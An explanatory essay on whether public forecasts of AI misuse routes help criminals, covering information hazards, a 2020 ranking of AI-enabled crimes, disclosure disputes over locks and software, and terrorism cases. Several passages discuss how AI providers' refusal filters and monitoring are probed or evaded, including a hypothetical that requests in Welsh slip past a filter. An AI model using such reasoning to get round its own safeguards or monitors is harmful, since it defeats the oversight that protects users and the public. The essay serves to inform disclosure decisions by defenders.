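# Whether public forecasts of specific AI misuse routes help attackers

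## What misuse forecasts contain and who reads them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, copy voices or find flaws in software can be used for crime as well as for honest work. A *misuse route* is a specific way of using an AI system to cause harm, such as cloning someone's voice to commit fraud. A *misuse forecast* is any published statement of which misuse routes are likely, serious or poorly defended against. Researchers, companies and governments publish these forecasts, and police forces, banks, AI companies and legislators can use them to decide where to put money and staff. Criminals can read them too, and people who study the problem disagree about how much criminals gain and what, if anything, publishers should leave out.

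### The documents and their readers

The simplest kind of misuse forecast is the *risk ranking*, in which experts list misuse routes and sort them by how worrying they are. A *red-team summary* reports what testers achieved when they tried to make a system do harm, usually by getting past its *safeguards*, the measures that stop or limit misuse.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) treats red-teaming as early evidence that a system can do a harmful thing at least once. Performance tests measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does it, ideally compared with the tools attackers already have. Monitoring real users shows whether anybody does it in practice, and AI companies publish some of those findings as threat reports. Probability forecasts look further ahead and give experts' estimates of how likely some misuse is, or when a system will be capable of it.

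Misuse forecasts do not all deserve equal trust. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of which had a success rate below 50%. They also note that the likelihood of misuse depends on attackers' skills, resources and intentions, which researchers struggle to determine.

Publishers still face pressure to say more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies partly on whether they publish their risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a system could lead to harm, with the dangerous details removed. One company scored 10% for this. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that California's SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to share how they govern and reduce risk, and that the EU's AI Act has its own transparency duties.

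### How a sentence can help an attacker

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so a forecast that leads criminals to try a scheme that cannot work is not an information hazard.

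The obvious information hazards are specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and general ideas that a capable person could develop without further help. In an *attention hazard*, the harm comes from pointing people at an idea, even with no new facts. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary who wants the most effective one faces a "vast search task", and anyone who publicly narrows the options does part of the searching. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are a better bet than chemicals or ordinary explosives. A defensive analysis therefore becomes more useful to an adversary as it gets better at identifying the worst vulnerabilities. Trying to suppress an idea can also be risky, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom catalogued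 these possible harms but did not try to establish how common or serious they are.

It helps an editor to sort the sentences in a draft by whether they would draw an attacker's attention to a promising route, reveal a weakness in a defence, or give a method. For example, the manager of a public swimming pool might write a report on people who get in without paying. "Most of them come through the café" draws attention to a route. "Nobody checks tickets at the café door after four" reveals a weakness. "Arrive at ten past four with wet hair and a towel, and the staff will take you for a returning swimmer" gives a method.

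Defenders could fix a weakness without instructions for exploiting it, though they might want those instructions later to test the fix. They can hardly fix it without learning that it exists. This makes information about weaknesses hard to handle, because the same description is useful to defenders and attackers. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025), which urges technology providers to publish their analyses of what could go wrong with their products, acknowledges that disclosing a missing or inadequate defence "potentially makes it easier to find and exploit", but argues that the flaw is real and needs attention anyway.

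*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which deals with tests of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, separates information that merely documents a weakness from information that "materially reduces the effort, expertise, or resources required to exploit it". This is close to the distinction between weakness and method. The document's guidance permits public reporting of broad attack categories, which is attention in the sense used here, but it also warns that test results may show adversaries which classes of attack are effective. A category name that is harmless in a list of twenty can therefore become informative when it appears at the top of a ranking.

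### The 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes

A ranking from University College London (UCL) illustrates the difficulty. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-day workshop in February 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. There, 31 people rated crimes that AI might make possible over the following 15 years. Fourteen participants came from universities, seven from companies and ten from public bodies, including Britain's National Crime Agency and National Cyber Security Centre.

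The delegates worked in groups of four to six. They wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid of 16 squares, arranged in columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that only one crime could occupy either extreme. Each group filled in a separate grid for each of four dimensions:

- harm to victims or to society
- criminal profit, meaning how far the crime would achieve its aim, whether money, terror or a ruined reputation
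- achievability, given the technology, data and engineering it would need
- difficulty of defeat, meaning how hard it would be to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable

(The paper's own word for the last of these is "defeatability", which is confusing, because a high score means that the crime is hard to defeat.)

The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' results and rescaled each dimension to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Then they combined the four numbers:

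severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The left-hand sum stands for the chance that a criminal could carry the crime out, and the right-hand sum for its impact. Severity is the smaller of the two, so a crime can't rank high on one alone. In an invented example, a crime scores +1.5 for achievability and +1 for difficulty of defeat, which gives a left-hand sum of 2.5. It scores −0.5 for harm and 0 for profit, so its severity is only −0.5. The crime would be easy to commit and hard to stop, but it ranks low because its impact would be small.

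Audio and video impersonation ranked first, with high scores on all four dimensions. Five other crimes were also in the highest group: driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each recipient, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. Forged art and music ranked last. Small robots that climb through letterboxes to steal keys also ranked low, partly because a cage over the letterbox stops them.

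A criminal choosing a crime would want three of the four scores, and a terrorist would want all four. Difficulty of defeat is the hardest to handle because the same information helps both defenders and attackers. A bank needs to know that a familiar voice on the telephone no longer proves who is calling, but a fraudster can profit from knowing it too. Caldwell and colleagues wrote that software for detecting impersonation might not work in the longer term and that changes in the public's behaviour might be the only effective defence, which warns the public but also tells attackers about a weakness.

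They also plotted the crimes by harm and difficulty of defeat, and suggested that the best targets for intervention were those that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat. The advice is sensible, but criminals can also see from it where defenders who follow it will spend less. A chart of this kind could encourage *substitution*, which means attackers moving from one route to another because of what they have learned.

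The ranking contains very little about how to commit the crimes it lists. A typical entry is a paragraph describing a type of crime. The organisers had collected many of their examples from academic papers, news reports and fiction, so most of the ideas were already public. The exercise added the order and the judgement of police and security specialists about which defences would work poorly.

Caldwell and colleagues do not discuss whether criminals might use the ranking, though they acknowledge other limits, including loose definitions and the influence of current events on the delegates' fears. They wrote for defenders, and UCL's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), described the purpose as helping policy makers and others to act before new "crime harvests" occurred. The findings also went out as a policy briefing, according to the Police Foundation's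 *AI enabled future crime* (2020).

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how public posts can influence the sources that AI search tools cite, and assesses its own potential for misuse. The paper includes its measurements because manipulators can already buy the know-how and defenders need the numbers to set priorities, but it leaves out the templates for generating content.

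The crime at the top of the 2020 list is now common. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its annual report on internet crime complaints, was the first to count AI-related fraud separately. It recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI thinks the true totals could be higher. Investment scams made up $632 million of the reported losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Schemes that used AI-written emails and cloned voices to deceive businesses made up another $30 million or more. Calls that used a cloned voice to imitate a relative in an emergency cost victims over $5 million, PPC Land reported.

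The delegates had expected impersonation for gain to work best against individuals, but it has also harmed organisations. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. A quarter of victims had lost more than $1 million. These figures cover only fraud and deepfakes, so they can't be used to check the entry on driverless vehicles.

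The forecast was right about impersonation, but that does not mean it contributed to the crimes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), from the start of 2020, already mentions criminals who had faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The ranking appeared that August. At least some fraudsters had therefore used the top-ranked method before the ranking was published, and the loss figures cannot show whether others later got the idea from it.

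### What attackers lack

A sentence helps an attacker only if it supplies something the attacker lacked. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These six attributes suit a company deciding what to test before it releases a model. Judging a document requires only a coarser division of attackers, by whether they lack ideas, skill, materials or motive.

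An established fraud gang may have staff, money and technical ability but no particular plan for using AI. A ranking of misuse routes could save it some searching. The ranking helps less if the gang would soon have found the same route without it, which is called *independent discovery*.

People who lack skill gain much more from a method than from a ranking. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that published research helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, while working code is most useful to weaker programmers. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, mainly helps people who could not afford to train one.

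Other attackers lack equipment, data, accomplices or access to the target, which text seldom provides. The UCL delegates gave attacks on AI-controlled systems lower achievability scores because such attacks typically require detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. A description of a weakness can still help these attackers if it reveals a target that requires fewer of these resources.

Most readers of any forecast have no motive to commit the crimes it describes. A report that describes a crime as lucrative and hard to detect could in principle tempt someone, but this seems the least likely way for a dry ranking to do damage.

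Publishers can also misjudge which attackers to worry about. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American government analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat came instead from criminals, who used encryption to hide from the police.

Anyone drafting a forecast has to decide which sentences defenders need, which attackers could use, and what to do where the two overlap. The author can publish everything or limit the detail. *Aggregated release* means publishing totals, categories or ranges in place of individual routes, systems or weaknesses, and *tiered access* means publishing a summary for everyone and giving the detail only to vetted readers. The author can also delay publication. In *coordinated disclosure*, the people who can fix a flaw hear of it first and the public hears later, usually by a set deadline. Someone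 assessing a forecast that is already public can only leave it alone, add to it, or ask for changes, which may draw attention to the passage.

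## Working out what a document adds to attackers' knowledge

Authors who want to publish a misuse forecast often argue that it adds nothing because criminals already know what is in it or would soon find out, an argument people were making about locks in the 1850s.

### The lock dispute

In 1851, the year of the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked locks by Bramah and Chubb, two English makers with a high reputation for security. A public argument followed about whether anyone should discuss such things openly. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), answered that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and had known a good deal about lock-picking long before locksmiths talked about it. They recalled an earlier scare about adulterated milk. Describing the methods had taught the milkmen nothing, they wrote, and had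 taught buyers to be careful. Honest people needed to know that their locks were weak, because dishonest people would probably be the first to use the fact. (Hobbs also had locks of his own to sell.)

The reply is plausible for professional burglars, but Hobbs and Dodd gave no evidence about anyone else. According to an account printed in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, "very few people did know" about the method, even though the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained it nearly twenty years earlier. By that account, Hobbs's celebrated demonstration then taught it to every lock-picker in England who had the tools and skill to use it.

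Knowing the method did not guarantee success either. In a note to the 1868 edition of the treatise, a Mr Smyth defended Bramah's locks by pointing out that Hobbs had needed sixteen days to open an old one. Another man kept a Bramah lock for a year, spent his evenings making instruments, and never got it open.

The dispute came back in 2003 over master-keyed locks, which let one key open every door in a building. The computer scientist Matt Blaze had shown that a person with one ordinary key and access to its lock could work out the master key. Locksmiths sent him angry letters. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) noted that most of the letters complained both that everyone already knew this and that it was much too dangerous to publish. He thought these complaints contradicted each other, but both can be true if "everyone" means locksmiths and experienced burglars and the danger comes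 from people who are neither.

Blaze found considerable evidence that people had rediscovered the method over the years and passed it on as folklore. Schneier (2003) wrote in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that locksmiths and criminals had known it for over a century. In this case secrecy mainly kept the knowledge from buyers, who had the best reason to want it and kept buying the locks although designs that resisted the attack were available.

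### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire argued that two conflicting slogans about secrecy are each right in some conditions, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system is not safe if its safety depends on outsiders not knowing how it works. In the Second World War the slogan was "loose lips sink ships", because careless talk about a sailing could reach the enemy.

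| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A list of misuse routes copied from well-known news stories belongs in the public domain box, but a report that a widely used identity check no longer works belongs under information sharing. Such a report helps both attackers and defenders, so its author has to weigh whether to publish it.

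Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and nobody can order them to act. This is true of a fraud that works on any bank customer, but usually not of a weakness in one company's AI model, because whoever finds the weakness can tell the company privately and the company can fix it.

To estimate how much disclosure helps attackers, Swire asked how much a defence is worth while it stays hidden. An early draft of the model, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in. If he survives, he tells his friends, who walk round it, and the leaves become useless. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another elsewhere.

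The finished model has five variables:

- how well the hidden defence works at the first attack
- how many attacks there are
- how much attackers learn from each attack
- how well attackers communicate with one another
- how far the defender alters the defence between attacks

Secrecy is worth more when the first and last are high, and less when the other three are high. Swire did not assign numbers to any of the five.

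A *hosted* AI model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The provider might have an undisclosed filter that blocks requests for help with fraud, much as a museum might have a hidden alarm sensor in one gallery.

The sensor may get a burglar arrested on his first attempt, whereas a fraudster stopped by the filter can reword his request within seconds. The number of attacks also differs greatly. A museum might face one serious burglary in ten years, while a single user can send a model hundreds of requests in an evening, unless the provider limits requests or closes the account. Swire reported in 2001 that US military computers were already facing over 10,000 attacks a month.

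A fraudster whose request is refused learns that the filter exists and roughly what triggers it. He learns much less from silent monitoring. Swire made the same distinction between a pit, which is revealed when someone falls in, and a hidden camera, which is not. A burglar who sets off a museum alarm learns where the sensor was, but perhaps too late to benefit. If an AI provider quietly records suspicious requests and closes the account a week later, the user can't easily tell which request was to blame. A document that reveals what the monitoring looks for therefore adds more to attackers' knowledge than one that lists what the model refuses to do.

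Fraudsters can send a successful prompt to thousands of others, who can all use it against the same model. Burglars can also share the position of a museum's sensor, but it helps them only at that museum. The AI provider can change its filter for every user at once, so a published way around it may stop working within days, though retraining the model would take longer. If the museum's staff think to move the sensor, they can do it in an afternoon.

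Together, these variables suggest that secrecy about an ordinary refusal filter gives little lasting protection, and that a plan of the museum's sensors should stay secret. For AI providers, the case for secrecy is strongest for monitoring, because attackers learn little about it through trial and error.

Swire also warned against assuming that attackers share everything they know. The network security experts he interviewed thought that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who followed somebody else's instructions without understanding them and got stuck if a step failed. A capable AI assistant might now help such attackers get past the failed step, so this delay has probably shrunk.

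### What the critics said

Swire posted the paper to Full Disclosure, a computer security mailing list, and asked for comments. Replying in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity called it "academic fluff" and denied that anyone could reason by analogy from physical security to computer security (Aitel, 2004). Swire answered that a firewall, which filters traffic into a network, does much the same job as guards at a gate, because both admit some arrivals, turn others away and search harder when the threat is greater.

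Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, had a better objection to the word "attack". He pointed out that someone looking for flaws in a program normally has a copy on their own machine and can restart it as often as they like, so there is no meaningful "first attack". He allowed an exception for web applications, which researchers have to examine on somebody else's computers.

The same distinction applies to AI models. A hosted model falls under Aitel's exception because the provider can watch, limit and ban the people testing it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can test it in private indefinitely, and the developer can't alter that copy. Attackers are therefore more likely to find a weakness in a downloadable model for themselves, but if a document reveals one, nobody can withdraw or repair every copy. Aitel meant to refute Swire's model, but his objection makes it more useful by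 showing that one should ask who controls the system before counting the attacks.

On another mailing list, Interesting People, Byrden (2004) objected to Swire's statement that disclosure cannot both help and hurt security. In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden thought this treated disclosure as all or nothing. Cryptographers, for example, often recommend publishing a system's method for scrambling messages while keeping secret the *key*, the particular number that unscrambles them.

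This is right, and Swire's own table has a box for disclosures that help both sides. Swire also pointed out in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) that the original paper told readers to keep passwords secret. The practical question is which details resemble keys. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. Defenders can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage, and they can calculate how hard a random key is to guess.

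An AI provider can treat a filter's exact threshold somewhat like a key, because it can change the number at will. It can also publish that it filters requests and reviews accounts. A weakness fits neither category well. Suppose testers find that requests in Welsh get past the filter. An attacker could discover this quickly by trying a few languages, and the provider can't fix it as easily as it could change a password. Byrden's point helps an author divide up a document, but the author still has to decide separately how to handle the weaknesses.

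Barry Fitzgerald, another contributor to Full Disclosure, thought Swire had exaggerated the difference between soldiers and open-source programmers. He argued that programmers who call for openness mean openness about software that people have received and rely on, and do not claim a right to see a program its author never distributed. This distinction strengthens the case for telling customers about weak locks and banks about weak voice checks, since they depend on these protections, but it does much less to justify publishing a company's internal monitoring rules.

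In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, gadgeteer (2004) disputed one of the paper's physical examples, the secret watch list of suspected terrorists. He observed that a suspect doesn't need to steal the list, because he can board an aeroplane and see whether he gets special treatment. Although gadgeteer gave up on the paper at page 8, his point is a good one. Attackers can sometimes probe a physical defence easily and repeatedly, so an author should check whether they can instead of assuming that every physical defence resembles the museum at night.

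The model's most serious weakness is that nobody can measure its variables well. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* singled out how much attackers learn from each attack, which is hard to estimate and harmful to underestimate. Swire agreed that estimating it was often hard. Aitel complained that the paper offered no reproducible test and did not define "effective" secrecy. The model can help identify what to ask about a document, but not how much harm a particular paragraph would do.

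### How soon would someone else find it?

Swire compared the open-source view to a strong form of the efficient-markets hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, public or private. If hackers were equally efficient, they would learn nothing from a published flaw. According to a reply on the Shostack blog, attackers need to know only enough, not everything, and the hard part is judging how well their underground market in information works. Programmers had told Swire that finding new flaws takes considerable skill and hard work. Aitel replied that most people who do it earn somewhere between a petrol-station attendant and a first-year lawyer, and he took that pay as a rough measure of its difficulty.

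Two studies from 2017 estimated how often separate parties find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, used data on more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The software's makers did not know about the flaws when the exploits' owners acquired the exploits. The study estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,000 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that at least two parties independently find 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year.

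The difference matters to anyone relying on independent discovery. If the yearly rate *r* stayed constant, the chance of someone else finding a flaw within *t* years would be

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

Over three years this comes to about 16% at RAND's rate and 49% at a rate of 20%. (The constant rate is a simplification, since people often find the same flaw at about the same time.)

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. RAND checked a private collection of flaws against public disclosures, so it missed cases where another group had found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues used developers' records of popular software, which many people were searching at once, often for rewards, so duplicate reports were more likely. Their figures also leave out flaws that people found but never reported. Neither rate therefore fully measures what criminals know, and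 neither supports the claim that attackers would have found nearly everything within months.

AI tools have since made searching easier. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) describes how the security researcher Sean Heelan gave an OpenAI model the relevant part of the Linux operating system's code and asked it to look for a flaw he had already found by hand. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, 20 runs would have about an 81% chance of finding it at least once if the runs were independent, though someone would still have to separate the real finding from the false ones. In a larger test, the model also found a flaw that Heelan had not known about, and models have improved a great deal since then.

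Google described a different kind of rediscovery in *A summer of security* (2025). Its AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that, according to Google, only attackers had known about. Google's threat intelligence staff had supplied clues that something was about to happen. A hint about where to look helped the defenders, and would presumably help an attacker with a similar tool just as much.

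Both examples suggest that the 2017 figures are now too low for software that AI can search easily, though neither gives a new yearly rate to compare with them. Higher rates reduce the benefit of keeping a software flaw secret for long. A sentence that narrows the search is also more useful now, because the reader no longer needs much skill to do the rest.

Publishing a flaw can do harm even if attackers would eventually have found it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster, even though attackers might have found some of the flaws later anyway. The harm depends on how much earlier attackers learn of the flaw and on what defenders do in that time.

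### Why conclusions about software may not hold for AI

AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments about publication from computer security. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding it back was futile. A University of Washington team released Grover, a generator of fake news, partly because they thought malicious actors could easily build one anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe examined these arguments and concluded that lessons from disclosing software flaws may not apply to AI research.

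The first factor in what a document adds is *counterfactual possession*, which means that the attacker would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it independently or hearing it from another attacker. The second is the attacker's ability to absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on whether attackers would read and understand the document, whether it contains everything they need, and whether they can use defensive knowledge for their own purposes. For example, a description of a detection system may help someone evade it.

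Defenders, too, may already know what a document says or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe add three more considerations for defenders: how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to spread. All three favor defenders of software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Defending against Blaze's master keys is expensive, because the owner of a vulnerable building has to replace its locks.

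Many AI misuse routes are more like the locks, with weaknesses that are hard to fix. Cloned voices work because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that is hard to give up. Software that detects AI-generated speech might help, but using it on phone calls could mean monitoring private conversations and raising false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe also think that large technology companies, with their many AI researchers, may be more likely than attackers to make the relevant discoveries themselves, in which case publication would give these defenders little new information. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

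They were writing mainly about research results, code and trained models, and a misuse forecast usually gives an attacker far less than any of these. Their argument about remedies still applies to forecasts. If a forecast describes a gap in a hosted model's filter, the provider may be able to close it quickly, as with software, but no patch can stop elderly people from believing cloned voices.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that a rival group will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe, unusually, would leave both points out of the decision and ask what rule the whole field should follow. They are right to ignore future papers, since otherwise every author could point to the next one and nobody would hold anything back. But attackers can already read existing papers, so an estimate of what a new document adds has to take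 those papers into account.

### A checklist for a draft

An author can go through a draft with these questions:

1. Which kind of attacker would use this sentence, and what do they lack?
2. Could that attacker find the information today, using sources they actually read, without knowing the answer in advance?
3. If they could not, how many people are looking for it, and how soon would one of them probably succeed?
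4. Can attackers probe the system cheaply, and can the defender notice them or alter the defence?
5. Does the attacker have the skill, equipment and access to use the information?
6. What does the whole document contain that its separate sources do not?

To answer the second question, it is better to ask a colleague who has not read the draft to look for the information, using the AI tools that an attacker would have. The author can then note how long the colleague takes and what they miss. The author's own search is a poor test, because someone who already knows that a fact is on page 212 of a technical manual will find it in a minute and conclude that anyone could.

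It is also a mistake to consider only the most capable attackers, because a government's hackers may already know everything in a report that would be new to a small fraud gang. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend considering the whole population of wrongdoers. The opposite mistake is to assume that a beginner becomes dangerous after reading one sentence, when they may also need time to work out how to use it.

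The last question is needed because a document can help attackers even when every fact in it is already public. The US Government Accountability Office has remarked that its testers' information was not new, but that covers only the separate pieces, not what someone could learn from combining them. Suppose an analyst reads 300 public court judgments about insurance fraud, which very few people would do, and records in a table which of the insurer's checks caught each fraudster. The table shows that one company's telephone check has never caught anybody. A fraudster could otherwise have learned this only by reading all 300 judgments, so the table saves him several weeks, and he can use it to choose which company to target.

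## Evidence from terrorism and biological weapons

Bostrom argued that defenders who keep talking about one threat may steer an adversary towards it. A terrorist leader once wrote that this had happened to him, and people who worry about publishing threats still quote him. Most of the field's other well-known cases are disputes over whether to publish, in which nobody knows whether any attacker was paying attention.

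### Al-Zawahiri's message

After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, who had died in an American airstrike that November. The computers contained a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had sent to Atif on 15 April 1999.

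Al-Zawahiri was reporting on a book about germ weapons. He wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly saying that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. The following month he and Atif started a chemical and biological weapons programme, according to Pita and Gunaratna's account for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

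This is unusually good evidence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious reason to flatter or frighten anyone, and he wrote just as the two men were deciding what to do. He did not say which warnings he meant. One candidate is a November 1997 television appearance in which William Cohen, then the US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. This was a great exaggeration. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

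George Tenet, who was director of the CIA at the time, gave a different explanation. In his memoirs, he wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be true. Sarin is a chemical weapon, and the attack could have started a general interest that later warnings turned towards biological weapons. The attack was also one of the reasons American officials had begun to give warnings, but al-Qaeda would have seen it on the news without them.

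Some of the evidence for al-Qaeda's interest predates both events. Pita and Gunaratna report that the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work to a longstanding ambition and cites bin Laden's description of acquiring such weapons as a religious duty. Bin Laden said this in 1998, after Cohen's broadcast, so the committee is better evidence that the interest came first. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* adds two possible motives: al-Qaeda's nuclear programme was making no progress, and the group wanted a deterrent against the United States.

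American warnings therefore probably did not make al-Qaeda want to kill large numbers of people. They quite plausibly acted as an attention hazard, directing an existing wish toward a particular kind of weapon. Nobody can say how many months or years later al-Qaeda would have become interested in that kind of weapon without them.

Al-Qaeda took an interest in biological weapons but did not get very far. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought it best to find a specialist, and he used the book's references to compile a reading list. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, travelled to Europe on al-Qaeda's behalf. He complained about the money and failed to obtain a harmful strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and less than a year before the invasion of Afghanistan stopped the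 work. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first estimated, but there is no public evidence that it produced a usable weapon.

Al-Qaeda lacked skill and materials, and the warnings supplied neither. The warnings were also partly wrong, because germ weapons are not simple to make. Aum Shinrikyo, which had much more money than al-Qaeda, had also failed with anthrax. A false claim that something is easy can waste an attacker's time, but this one wasted only a few thousand dollars and the efforts of a handful of people. That is too little to justify exaggeration as a defence, and a richer or luckier group might have responded to the same warnings and succeeded.

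Defenders also heard the warnings. The director of the World Trade Center said in 2001 that security officials had described chemical and biological attacks as the coming wave. He had bought protective suits and paid to train staff for such attacks.

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's effort after 2001 to find out what weapons of mass destruction al-Qaeda had. His later history, *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), argues that the group's leaders chose weapons for how well they would destroy the intended targets, not for how easy they were to get. Al-Zawahiri called off a planned gas attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". If Mowatt-Larssen is right, such a group would care more about the harm column of a ranking like UCL's than about the achievability column. Al-Zawahiri's message only partly supports this, since he mentioned both the destructive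 power of germ weapons and the claim that they were simple to produce.

### The milk paper

A government department tried to stop the publication of Wein and Liu's *Analyzing a bioterror attack on the food supply* (2005), and there is a record of what defenders did. Wein and Liu mathematically modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into milk on its way to consumers. They estimated that several hundred thousand people could swallow the toxin unless doctors recognised the first cases quickly. They thought that testing milk during processing could remove the threat for less than one cent per gallon.

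Lawrence Wein, a Stanford professor, briefed senior officials and dairy industry representatives in the autumn of 2004. Officials did not follow up, and he assumed they had decided that everything in the paper was already public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on 25 May 2005, but Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, wrote to the academy asking it not to.

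Simonson called the paper a "road map for terrorists", according to Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*. HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* reported that he complained in his letter of very detailed information about weak points in the supply chain and very precise information about doses. In the terms used earlier, he objected to the paper's disclosure of weakness and method as well as to the attention it drew. The department could not forbid publication because the data were not classified. Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* that the journal waited about a month, then published the paper without substantive changes. Wein had meanwhile described the scenario in the *New York Times*.

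Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial, which Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes at length. He thought open publication could make the country safer because other scientists could correct the analysis and think of better defences, such as a faster test for the toxin. State governments and the public would also learn about the danger, whereas a federal government that relied on secret studies by contractors might badly overestimate or underestimate it. He added that anyone could find all the critical information with a simple Google search.

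The last point is the argument from counterfactual possession, and it is incomplete. A search would find the separate facts, but Wein and Liu had combined them in a model that showed which mattered most. They wrote the paper to show this, and Alberts expected defenders to learn from it. He could fairly have replied that an attacker with access to milk does not need a model of the whole supply chain, while somebody deciding where to put tests does, but his editorial relied on the simpler claim that terrorists would learn nothing.

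Clay Detlefsen, of the International Dairy Foods Association, made nearly the opposite complaint in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), writing that defenders had learned nothing new. Government scientists had studied a similar threat from communists in the 1950s, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had raised the current one with the industry in 2002. Since then, farmers and processors had introduced new seals for milk tankers, restricted access to plants and screened employees, all without publicity. Wein, however, said he saw no shift in the industry or the government from thinking about food safety to thinking about food security.

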